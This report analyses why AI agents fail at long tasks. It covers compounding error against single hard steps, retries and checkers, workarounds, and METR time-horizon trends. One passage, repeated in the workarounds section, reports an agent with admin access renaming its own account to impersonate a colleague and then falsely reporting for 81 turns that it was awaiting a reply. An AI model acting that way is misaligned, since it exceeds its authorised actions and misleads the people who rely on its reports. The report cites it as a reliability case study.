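# Single hard steps that keep AI agents from finishing long tasks alone, and how suddenly they fall

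## How a long task fails: many small risks or one hard step

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal through a sequence of its own actions. A large language model chooses the actions, and the software around it, called a scaffold, provides tools and memory and allows repeated attempts. These agents repair software, analyse data, operate web browsers and carry out parts of research projects. They have become good at short, well-specified jobs. On longer jobs, they often do most of the work, but a person has to finish it.

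An agent can fail at a long job for two quite different reasons. Every part of the job may carry a small risk of failure, and over a long job these risks add up to a large one. Or one part may be almost beyond the agent while it handles all the others easily. Someone who records only whether the agent finished can't tell these cases apart, but they suggest different futures. If small risks are the trouble, agents should manage longer and longer jobs as their error rates fall. If one part is the trouble, an agent might go suddenly from almost never finishing the job alone to nearly always doing so once it can handle that part. However, simple arithmetic shows that a single obstacle doesn't always lead to a sudden jump.

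### Steps, scores and time horizons

A *step* is a part of a task that the agent must complete before the task counts as finished. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recommend that test designers define each step (they write "stage") by a condition that a grader can check, such as the integration tests passing, rather than by turns or tool calls. The number of actions is a poor guide to the number of steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that an agent that spends 50 actions failing at the same small part of a simple task is still failing at a short task.

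Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run of this sort in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, clone the repository, and start a server. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. It completed none of the three steps in 98 logged actions.

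*End-to-end success* is a yes-or-no measure of whether the agent finishes the whole task with no human help. A *partial score* is the share of steps or milestones the agent completes in a run, whether or not it finishes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes a partial score for 46 long tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer terminal. An automatic grader inspects the files, outputs and running services the agent leaves behind and gives each subtask a mark r between 0 and 1. The partial score is the weighted average of the marks, Σwr / Σw. The weights w are equal unless the designers put more on the final goal.

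Partial scores and completion rates can differ widely. Grok 4.5, the strongest of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested, had a mean partial score of 0.51 but earned full marks on only 19.6% of the tasks. Across all the models, 90 runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and only 50 scored higher. Similarly, in *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test of robot control, a model named π0.5 completed 13.5% of the complex tasks but had a partial score of 0.44. Such a gap does not prove that a single hard step caused the failures, because mediocre performance across twenty steps would also produce one. The terminal tasks also had a 90-minute limit, so some of the near-misses may have run out of time.

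The most widely quoted measure of progress on long tasks is the *time horizon*, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines p(t) as the chance that an AI solves a task that takes a skilled person time t. This chance falls as t grows, and the 50% horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half. For GPT-4, it is about four minutes. METR timed software engineers on most of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate for the other 29%. The horizon does not count the time the AI takes.

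How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to the steps it involves. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred shallow, independent renames in a code base with a migration from the database schema through storage and the programming interface to the client, where each part depends on the one before it. Both could take an engineer an afternoon, but an agent may find one part of the migration far harder than an engineer does.

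### One rule, two structures

Suppose a task has n steps in a fixed order and the agent must pass every one. Its chance of finishing is then the product of its chances at the separate steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance of passing step 1, p₂ the chance of passing step 2 once step 1 is complete, and so on. Reliability engineers multiply probabilities in the same way for components in series, where one failed component stops the whole machine. In an example from Peng and colleagues, an agent that passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time should finish both 72% of the time.

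When all n steps have the same success rate p, the rule gives a pⁿ chance that they all succeed. For four repairs at 80% each, that is about 41%. Wang and colleagues note that at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. This is *compounding failure*, in which many small, roughly equal risks accumulate over the steps. The half-life model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) is a continuous-time version, with a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human.

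A *gating step* is one step with a success rate far below the others, which therefore determines whether the agent finishes. The product rule still applies, and because every other factor is at most 1, the agent's chance of finishing can't be higher than its success rate on the gating step.

Take two invented agents, each with a task of 20 steps.

- Agent A passes every step 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.
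- Agent B passes 19 steps 99.5% of the time and the remaining step 13.4% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.995¹⁹ × 0.134, which is also about 12%.

Both agents finish the whole task equally often, but improving individual steps affects them very differently. Making one of Agent A's steps perfect raises its completion rate from 12.2% to 13.5%. Perfecting all 19 of Agent B's good steps raises its rate only to 13.4%, but bringing its bad step up to the level of the others raises it to 90%. Taking logarithms turns the product of the steps' success rates into a sum, which shows how much each step contributes to the total loss. Each of Agent A's steps contributes a twentieth of its total, while the one bad step accounts for about 95% of Agent B's.

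Partial scores don't always distinguish the two agents. If a grader credits each step on its own, Agent A averages 90% and Agent B 95%, close enough for noise to hide the difference. If a run ends at the first failed step, Agent A gets through about 40% of the task on average. Agent B's average depends on where the hard step is. It is about 91% if that step comes last, 51% if it comes tenth, and 13% if it comes first. A hard step near the end produces the familiar pattern of an agent that does nearly everything but rarely finishes. A hard step at the start makes the agent look incapable, although it could do the other 19 steps.

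The product rule rests on assumptions that real agents break. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists those behind the equal-step version: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Independence often fails because an agent builds on its own earlier output. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test that links software bugs into chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each began from a correct code base, and 36.5% when they inherited their own previous changes. A drop like that can make later steps look intrinsically hard when the difficulty comes from the agent's earlier changes.

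The same paper therefore treats the product of the agent's success rates on each step, measured from a clean starting point, as a baseline to compare with its success rate on the whole task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise calls independent compounding a "useful null model" and interprets the evidence as showing two clusters of runs, those that go fine and those that go badly off course. Two clusters could come from a single hard step, but they could also come from an early error that makes everything after it go wrong.

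### What retries and checking can cure

Suppose the agent can try each step up to three times. If it notices every failure and the tries are independent, a step with success rate p per try fails only when all three tries fail, so its success rate becomes 1 − (1 − p)³.

With three attempts at each step, Agent A's failure rate per step falls from 10% to 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and its completion rate rises from 12% to 98%. Agent B's success rate on its hard step rises from 13.4% to 35%, and because its other steps are now almost certain to succeed, its completion rate is also 35%. Agent B would need 28 attempts at the hard step to reach 98%.

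The reason is that retrying raises the *failure* rate to a power, which shrinks a small rate enormously but a rate near 1 much less (0.866³ is still 0.65). Checking and repetition therefore work best on long tasks full of easy steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case. Without any repair, an agent would have to hold its error rate to about one in 1.4 million steps to finish a million steps half of the time. A system called MAKER, which corrects errors move by move, completed a disk-moving puzzle of that length with no errors. The puzzle had no gating step, since each of MAKER's component agents had the winning strategy in its prompt and the error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew.

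*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that with unlimited attempts and perfect checking, retrying removes error entirely on any step the agent can do at all, and that the expected number of attempts grows as one over the success rate. Under those conditions, Agent B's bad step would take seven or eight attempts on average, and its whole task about 27, against 22 for Agent A, so the gating step adds only modest work. But Agent B's bad step is a mild one. At a success rate of 1%, a step takes 100 attempts on average, and three attempts bring the chance of success to only 3%. At a success rate of zero, no number of attempts helps. The conditions also seldom hold, because agents overlook their errors and a second attempt tends to resemble the first.

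The first question is whether the agent notices its errors. The same paper also considers an agent that receives no signal of correctness. Later outputs never reveal a wrong turn, so the agent can only sample many answers at each step and aggregate them. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) measured how many errors a real checker caught in the work of a commercial business-analysis agent. The checker recalculated the agent's spreadsheets and compared the results with the instructions. It flagged about 20% of the true errors, and the agent repaired about three quarters of those. Dastidar's company sells the system, and the estimate comes from 400 examples of one kind of task, so the figure is indicative at best. If only one error in five is caught, three attempts per step take Agent A from 12% to no more than 18%, and Agent B to 15%.

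Checking also has a price. Dastidar writes the success rate of a checked step as

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

where c is the share of errors that the checker catches, r the share of caught errors that the agent repairs, f the share of correct results that the checker wrongly flags, and b the share of those that the agent then spoils. The checker helps only if (1 − p)cr exceeds pfb. With Dastidar's values for c and r, a checker on Agent A's steps does net good as long as it ruins fewer than about one correct result in 60. On Agent B's 19 good steps the limit is about one in 1,300. Dastidar saw no spoiled results in the spreadsheet test, but a cautious engineer would place the checker at the gating step and leave the easy steps alone.

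Agents can have evidence of an error and still not act on it. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, something on the record contradicted the agents' error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, the figures don't measure how often agents catch their mistakes in runs that succeed.

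The same 95 runs are evidence on whether a second attempt is independent of the first. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result from SWE-agent, a scaffold for coding tasks. With GPT-4 as the model, edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. They note that harder tasks may explain part of such a drop.

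Nguyen and Fithian found it wrong to treat repeated runs of one AI on one task as independent, even after allowing for the task's difficulty. In their model, each AI has its own success probability on each task, which varies around the predicted value, and a correlation ρ between runs measures how much it varies. Their ρ describes whole tasks, but applying it to single steps, with ρ set at 0.5 purely for illustration, changes the retry calculation a good deal. With three attempts per step, Agent A reaches 46% and Agent B 22%. Giving Agent B 28 attempts at its bad step brings that step to about 42%, compared with 98% if the attempts were independent.

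| Three attempts per step unless stated | Agent A (20 steps at 90%) | Agent B (19 at 99.5%, one at 13.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 12% | 12% |
| Every error noticed, attempts independent | 98% | 35% |
| One error in five noticed, attempts independent | 18% | 15% |
| Every error noticed, attempts correlated (ρ = 0.5) | 46% | 22% |

The two agents thus differ most under ideal conditions, and the difference fades as conditions worsen. An agent that cannot see its errors gains almost nothing from retries, whether its task has many small risks or one hard step. Retries can therefore help tell the two apart only when the checking is good. If the completion rate stays low despite generous, well-checked retries, one hard step is the likelier explanation.

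An agent can also recover without repeating a step. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The numbers are illustrative. Because every step carries the same risks, the model describes how an agent escapes compounding failure but does not cover a step that the agent cannot do.

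### How abruptly completion arrives

The success rates have been held fixed so far. The derivation below lets them rise with the agent's general capability to show how the agent becomes able to complete the whole task. This arithmetic is original to this report, not taken from a published study. It assumes that the steps are independent and come in a fixed order, that the agent gets one attempt at each, and that there is no workaround, meaning a different route to the goal that avoids the step.

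Call the agent's capability x, a single number that grows as models improve. Let the chance of passing a step follow the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that item-response theory, the statistics of exams, uses for the chance that a student answers a question correctly:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − d)))

The difficulty d is the capability at which the agent passes the step half of the time, and a is the steepness. When a is large, a small gain in capability takes the agent from almost always failing the step to almost always passing it. The odds of passing, s/(1 − s), equal e^(a(x − d)), so a gain of 1/a in capability multiplies them by e, about 2.7.

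In a gated task with 19 near-certain steps, the chance of finishing is about s(x), the chance of passing the remaining step. The odds of finishing are 1 to 9 at 10% completion and 9 to 1 at 90%, so they must grow by a factor of 81 between the two. That takes a capability gain of ln 81 / a, or about 4.4/a.

With 20 equal steps, the chance of finishing is s(x)²⁰. Completion reaches 10% when each step succeeds 89.1% of the time, and 90% when each succeeds 99.5% of the time. Between those points, the odds of success on a single step rise from about 8.2 to about 189, a factor of 23, which requires a capability gain of ln 23 / a, or about 3.1/a. At equal steepness, the evenly hard task therefore goes from 10% to 90% completion over a shorter stretch of capability than the gated one.

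| Equal steps in the task | Gain from 10% to 90% completion | Capability above d at 50% completion | How much steeper a single gating step must be to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4/a | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.7/a | 0.9/a | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 3.3/a | 1.9/a | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 3.1/a | 3.3/a | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 3.1/a | 5.0/a | 1.4 times |

Adding steps delays completion without limit, but the width in the second column stops shrinking just below 3.1/a. A gating step therefore makes completion more abrupt than in an evenly hard task with many steps only if its curve is at least about 1.4 times as steep as those of ordinary steps. If the gating step's curve is twice as steep as the ordinary ones, the width is 2.2/a. If it is half as steep, the width is 8.8/a, nearly three times that of the evenly hard task.

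Retries raise the threshold further. With three independent attempts at each step and every error noticed, the evenly hard task of 20 steps goes from 10% to 90% completion over about 1.5/a, while the gated task still needs about 3.5/a. The gating step would now have to be about 2.4 times as steep for the gated task to fall more suddenly. Better scaffolds can therefore make a task with no gating step fall quite suddenly, so a sharp rise in completion rate may not come from a single breakthrough.

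Completion of a gated task always follows the same curve as success on its gating step. If the agent learns that step slowly, completion rises slowly. If the step depends on something the agent either has or lacks, completion jumps. The other 19 steps don't affect the timing, so progress on them gives no warning. Suppose the gating step comes last and a run ends at its first failure. The partial score then stays at 95% while capability climbs towards d, however long that takes, and rises to just under 100% as completion goes from 10% to 90%. On the evenly hard task, the partial score rises from 37% to 95% over the same range of completion, so an observer can see completion coming. On the gated task, the partial score is about 95% both a year and a week before the agent can do the gating step.

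If the gating step comes early, the partial score is flat but low. If every step is graded separately, the partial score is already high in both tasks by the time the completion rate starts to rise, because an agent must succeed at each of 20 equal steps about 90% of the time to finish even a tenth of its runs. The two tasks are easier to tell apart before then, when rising capability moves the evenly hard task's partial score through 50% and 70% while the gated task's stays flat.

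Time-horizon data do not show how steep real steps are. In the baseline that Nguyen and Fithian use, the log-odds that AI j solves a task of human length t are αⱼ − β log₂ t, where αⱼ is the AI's ability and the slope β is the same for all AIs. This shared slope predicts held-out results better than METR's original version, which gave each AI its own. But a one-unit gain in ability raises the log-odds by one unit on every task, so every task in the model goes from 10% to 90% over the same range of ability. A fuller version of the model lets a task be more difficult than its length implies, so it can represent a hard step, but neither version can represent a *steep* one. Estimating steepness would require testing many AIs of closely spaced capability on the same step. Real tasks also lie somewhere between one gating step and 20 equal ones, and how their difficulty is spread over the steps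 has to be measured.

### Workarounds

Every calculation above assumes that the agent has to get through the hard step. Often it has another way round. If one route succeeds with probability q₁ and a second with probability q₂, and the agent can try the second after the first has failed, its chance of getting past the obstacle is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

because both routes have to fail for the agent to remain stuck. This value takes the place of the gating step's factor in the product rule. With q₁ = q₂ it is the formula for two attempts, so a retry is a workaround that uses the same route twice. A different route is usually worth more than a repeat, since it is less likely to fail for the same reason. Engineers who build backup systems out of dissimilar parts rely on the same idea.

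A workaround can help even if it takes many steps. Suppose Agent B finds a detour around its 13.4% step that consists of five steps at 90% each. The detour succeeds 59% of the time. With both routes available, the agent gets past the obstacle about 65% of the time (1 − 0.866 × 0.41), and the completion rate for the whole task rises from 12% to 59%. Because each step of the detour is easy, retries can make it reliable. With three independent attempts at each step and every error noticed, the detour alone would succeed more than 99% of the time.

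A step blocks a task only if every route around it is also unlikely to succeed, and the routes open to an agent depend on its tools and permissions as well as its skill. If there is an easier route, agents start completing the task when that route becomes passable, even if they never master the original hard step. Their completion rate then follows their success rate on the easier route, so a forecast of autonomy based on the hard step would get the date wrong.

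The formula holds under the same conditions as the retry calculation. The agent must notice that the first route has failed, the routes must fail independently, and the first attempt must leave the second possible. An agent that has to commit to one route in advance gets only that route's success rate. A sent message can't be unsent, and Wang and colleagues note that agents restored to an earlier state can repeat payments they have already made. The workaround must also be authorised. In their terms, a task has a set of authorised actions as well as a goal, and reaching the goal through unauthorised actions does not count as policy-compliant completion. When the agent in the simulated software company needed Alex Turner, it tried to work around the problem by giving its own account his name. The rename was not an authorised action, and the server never started.

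## The view that risk is spread evenly and autonomy lengthens steadily

On one view, AI agents fail at long tasks only because the risk of failure compounds over many steps, and the length of task they can finish alone will grow steadily. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post on the first time-horizon results, agents seem to struggle with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" more than they lack the skills for single steps. If so, agents already know how to do most of what a long task requires and mainly need to do it more reliably, with no breakthrough needed on any single step.

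### A half-life for AI agents

Ord turned this idea into a model with one number for each agent. He assumes that the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, is the same for every minute the task would take a person. The agent's chance of finishing a task of human length t is then

p(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the length at which the agent succeeds half of the time. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so Ord calls T the agent's half-life. It is also the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time at one hour succeeds 25% of the time at two hours and about 6% at four, because doubling the length squares the success rate.

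Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it must succeed on both days. Dividing a task into smaller steps doesn't change the total risk, so six ten-minute steps carry the same risk as one hour-long step.

Ord fitted the model to METR's results from March 2025, which covered 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR had described each agent with a two-parameter curve. Ord drew his one-parameter curves over METR's for six agents and judged that they fit about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He did no formal statistical comparison but recommended one.

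The constant-hazard model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers this within the margin of error, and given the noise he is probably right. But a hazard rate that declines over the course of a task would also lower the ratio.

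From the fit he infers, cautiously, what happens inside the tasks. They probably consist of many steps in sequence (he calls them subtasks), the agent has to pass every one, and the agents of 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People may be better at it. In METR's data, people succeeded about half of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would succeed about 6% of the time at six hours and less than 0.5% at twelve, yet at twelve hours they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's essay gives 12.5% and 6.25% for the two predictions, which is a slip. The rate should square with each doubling of length, not halve, and the corrected figures make the contrast stronger.)

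Ord also offers a more mundane explanation for the human results. The people METR tested differed in skill. If each person has a constant hazard rate but some have higher rates than others, the average success rate falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The same could happen with tasks, since some are riskier per minute than others. The constant-hazard model can therefore fit success rates that fall too slowly for a single exponential curve, but this also makes it hard to refute with averages alone.

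### From minutes to steps

The time a task takes a person is only a proxy for whatever makes long tasks hard. A task generally takes a person longer because it contains more things they have to know how to do, and an agent can fail at each one. It therefore makes sense to define the hazard rate per step instead of per minute.

Let h be the chance that the agent fails a step. It completes n steps with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls to one half at

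n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − h) ≈ 0.69 / h

At a hazard rate of 2%, the agent's horizon is 34 steps, about half the 69 steps at 1%. Halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon, so if the hazard rate falls exponentially over the years, the horizon grows exponentially. On this view, the growth in METR's chart reflects the steady fall in agents' error rates.

It is less clear why the hazard rate should fall at a steady pace. One conjecture is that it falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data, which developers have increased exponentially. Exponential growth in data would then produce an exponential fall in the hazard rate. This matters for forecasting because the trend would depend on that growth continuing. Developers can create endless practice problems in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but the practice takes computing power, and if growth in computing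 power slowed, horizons would grow more slowly too. Skill gained that way might also transfer poorly to fields where practice material is scarce.

A hazard rate of 2% in this derivation could mean that the agent has the same 2% chance of slipping on every step. It could also mean that 2% of the steps in a field are beyond the agent and that it does the rest without trouble, in which case long tasks fail more often because they are more likely to include an impossible step. Over a large collection of tasks, both assumptions give the same average success rate, 0.98ⁿ, but they predict different results when the agent attempts a single task repeatedly. An agent that slips at random fails in different places on different runs and finishes some of them, whereas an impossible step, or gating step, stops the agent every time.

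Ord's curves can't show that risk is spread evenly within a task, because they come from success rates across many tasks. The horizon can also grow steadily even if success on each task comes suddenly, since an average across tasks can still rise smoothly.

### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024, but the evidence came from only six models. The faster pace held up when METR re-estimated the trend with a larger task suite. The blog post *metr time horizons now 10x year* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

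Later estimates of growth are a little slower. METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method in March 2026. Poleg's *Old/New*, a chart built on METR's results file with models up to April 2026, gives fitted doubling times of about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. A doubling time of 129 days, just over four months, means about sevenfold growth a year.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizon of any one model. METR treats the time each task takes a person as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful human attempts and some had none. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, published on 29 November, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also change if METR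 recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how the difficulty of tasks for AI systems varies with the time humans need to complete them, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The flat stretch also fits poorly with Ord's model, which predicts that an agent with a half-life of one hour should succeed 98% of the time at 2 minutes and 71% at 30, whereas tasks of those lengths seem about equally hard for agents.

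METR has run out of tasks that are hard enough for the models at the top of the chart. To locate a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

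On 20 November, METR released a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The 16-hour warning applied to the earlier suite. The update's full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", so longer tasks have not solved the measurement problem.

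### What even risk would look like

If every stretch of a task carries the same small risk, repeated runs of one task should fail at different places, and some should succeed. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, so Ord's model gives it a success rate of 63% on 90-minute tasks and 40% on three-hour tasks. METR normally runs each task six times, and at success rates in that range, six independent runs would all succeed or all fail on only 3% to 7% of tasks. But METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between these two lengths and always failed on another third.

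Risk is therefore far from even across tasks. Tasks that take people the same time must differ greatly in difficulty for the agent. The tasks that GPT-5 always failed may contain a single step it can't do, or they may be hard throughout.

The split also limits how much retries help. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail, and a third succeed half of the time, three independent attempts raise overall success only from 50% to about 63%. If every task had a 50% chance of success, they would raise it to 88%.

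The view does better on its other main prediction, that a falling error rate provides warning before agents can finish long tasks. Under a constant hazard rate, each halving of the rate raises the success rate on a given task to its square root. If an agent completes a task 1% of the time, successive halvings raise its success rate to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. Going from 10% to 90% takes about four and a half halvings, which is two and a half years if the hazard rate halves every seven months and a year and a half if it halves every four. The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, and at the seven-month pace Ord expects it to reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At a four-month pace, the delay would be about two years.

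OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own agents, allows a rough check of this view. It estimates that from March to October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Halving a constant hazard rate would have raised the March rates to their square roots, 48% and 36%, which are close to the October rates. These are a company's estimates of its own agents, but success rose gradually on both groups of tasks, much as the view predicts.

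The rule for task length fits the same data less well. Tasks in the longer group take people about twice as long, so their success rate should be the square of the shorter group's, or 5% in March and 21% in October, but the reported rates were 13% and 35%. Extra length reduced success less than a constant hazard rate implies. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could cause this, as Ord warned, and so could a declining hazard rate, which Hamilton found in a separate analysis.

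The shape of the curve affects what can be inferred about errors from METR's trend. METR's 50% and 80% horizons double at about the same pace, and Ord concludes in the web version of his essay that the hazard rate must be halving at that pace, whether or not it is constant within a task. That is correct only if the rate is constant. If accumulated risk (minus the logarithm of the success rate) grows with the square root of task length, roughly the pattern in OpenAI's figures, halving the hazard rate throughout would make every horizon four times as long. Doubling the horizons would require the hazard rate to fall by only about 30%.

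### The limits its holders give

Ord claims only that something like a constant hazard rate appears to be roughly true of METR's tasks. He writes that it is unknown whether this applies to other kinds of task. He also notes that people quickly do some simple spatial reasoning that AI systems can't do at all, while AI systems quickly do rote mathematics that would take people a very long time. No model based only on human working time can account for both.

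METR says its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that each is self-contained, with a result a computer can check. The people who set the human times had little background knowledge of each task, so an experienced professional would often be faster. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole of their work instead of running automatic tests. Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, including that hardly any of them punish mistakes. An agent's hazard rate will be lower in tasks where it can undo most errors than in work where one bad action ends the job.

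Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of that gap, perhaps a factor of ten, may come from METR timing generally skilled people instead of experts in the field.

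Risk also differs between kinds of work in the same organisation. The agents at OpenAI succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. In METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and judged none of the designs useful. A single half-life can at best describe an agent within one of these kinds of work. A research project that combines several of them will be much riskier in some parts than in others, even if the risk within each kind is even.

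## The view that one missing skill holds back an otherwise capable system

If the risk of failure is concentrated in some kinds of work, one weak skill may decide whether an agent finishes a task it otherwise does well. The modest version of this view is that particular tasks are each held back by one skill, such as drawing for slide decks or getting hold of unpublished data for medical reviews. The strong version is that a single missing ability holds back autonomy in general, so that supplying it would let AI systems finish long tasks of nearly every kind. Most of the good examples support only the modest version, which could be true even if the strong one is false.

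### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI at work, argues for the modest claim in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025). In 2023 he and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly, which doesn't match people's sense of what is difficult. Mollick argues that a system works only as well as its worst part, so a small weakness, which he calls a bottleneck, can keep a very able AI from automating a task.

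In one of Mollick's examples, a research team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which gather the evidence on a medical question from many studies. By the team's estimate, the work took two days and would have taken people about 12 years of labour. The system screened more than 146,000 citations, extracted the data, ran the statistics and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data. Those gaps caused fewer than 1% of the errors, yet Mollick concludes that a human expert still has to handle such cases.

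That conclusion depends on the standard a reader sets. If fewer than one error in a hundred comes from missing data, filling the gap would barely change the error rate. The gap blocks full automation only for a reader who insists on all the data a human reviewer would have obtained, and then it blocks every review that needs such data. The system also lacks access more than skill, since any current language model can write a polite email asking an author for data. With a mail account and permission to use it, the agent might pass the step without any progress in AI, provided the authors reply.

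Mollick also counts delays as bottlenecks. AI may propose drug candidates far faster than chemists did, but clinical trials take time to recruit and monitor patients, and regulators still review the results by hand. These stages are slow rather than likely to fail, and a better model would not remove them.

Mollick calls the part that holds back a whole system a *reverse salient*, a term he borrows from the historian Thomas Hughes. A salient is a bulge in an advancing military front, and a reverse salient is a section that lags behind. Hughes studied the growth of electrical systems and noticed that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Mollick says AI companies direct their effort at such problems, as they did when mathematics became an obvious weakness. When they solve one, everything it was holding back becomes possible at about the same time.

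His main case is an image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro. AI companies had been making slide decks by having their models write code that built the slides, and the results were competent but dull. For over a year, the models had been able to choose and summarise the material. With the new image model, Google's NotebookLM application could draw each slide as a single picture, which poor image quality had previously ruled out. The same advance helped with documents and other visual work, which had also been held back by the lack of images with legible words and a coherent layout.

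The case illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence of a sudden jump in completion. Mollick compared a handful of decks by eye and did not measure a success rate. AI systems could already finish a deck by using code to draw the slides, and the new model improved the quality and range of styles. The new slides were pictures that users could not yet edit, so the model did not help anyone who needed an editable deck.

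Mollick advises readers to watch bottlenecks instead of benchmarks, and expects little warning before a bottleneck disappears. This fits a case where the agent has only one required step left to learn, but the change is sudden only if the agent also learns that step suddenly.

### Why the unevenness may last

Mollick takes a simple objection to the idea of lasting bottlenecks from the writer Tomas Pueyo. Human ability is more or less fixed and AI ability is growing quickly, so an AI that is relatively bad at something will in time be better at it than any person. An agent can be much worse at one skill than at its others and still be good enough at it for the task.

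Pueyo's argument holds only if the lagging skill improves along with the others, because a skill that doesn't improve keeps blocking the tasks that need it, no matter how good the others get. Mollick doubts that all skills are improving. Current language models do not permanently learn from the tasks they carry out, and a group of scientists that mapped AI abilities found rapid gains in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning but very little improvement in memory.

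Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk she gave in October 2025, offers reasons to expect the unevenness to continue. Helen Toner works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her reasons concern the work more than the models:

- **Checking.** Developers can train a model intensively on a task when they can score its attempts automatically, as in mathematics and coding. Nobody has a quick way to score a business strategy that takes years to play out.
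- **Context.** A code base is text, which a user can paste into a model's input. One of Toner's colleagues manages research grants through several awkward university portals, with guidance documents that are partly out of date, and has to know whom to ask for an exception.
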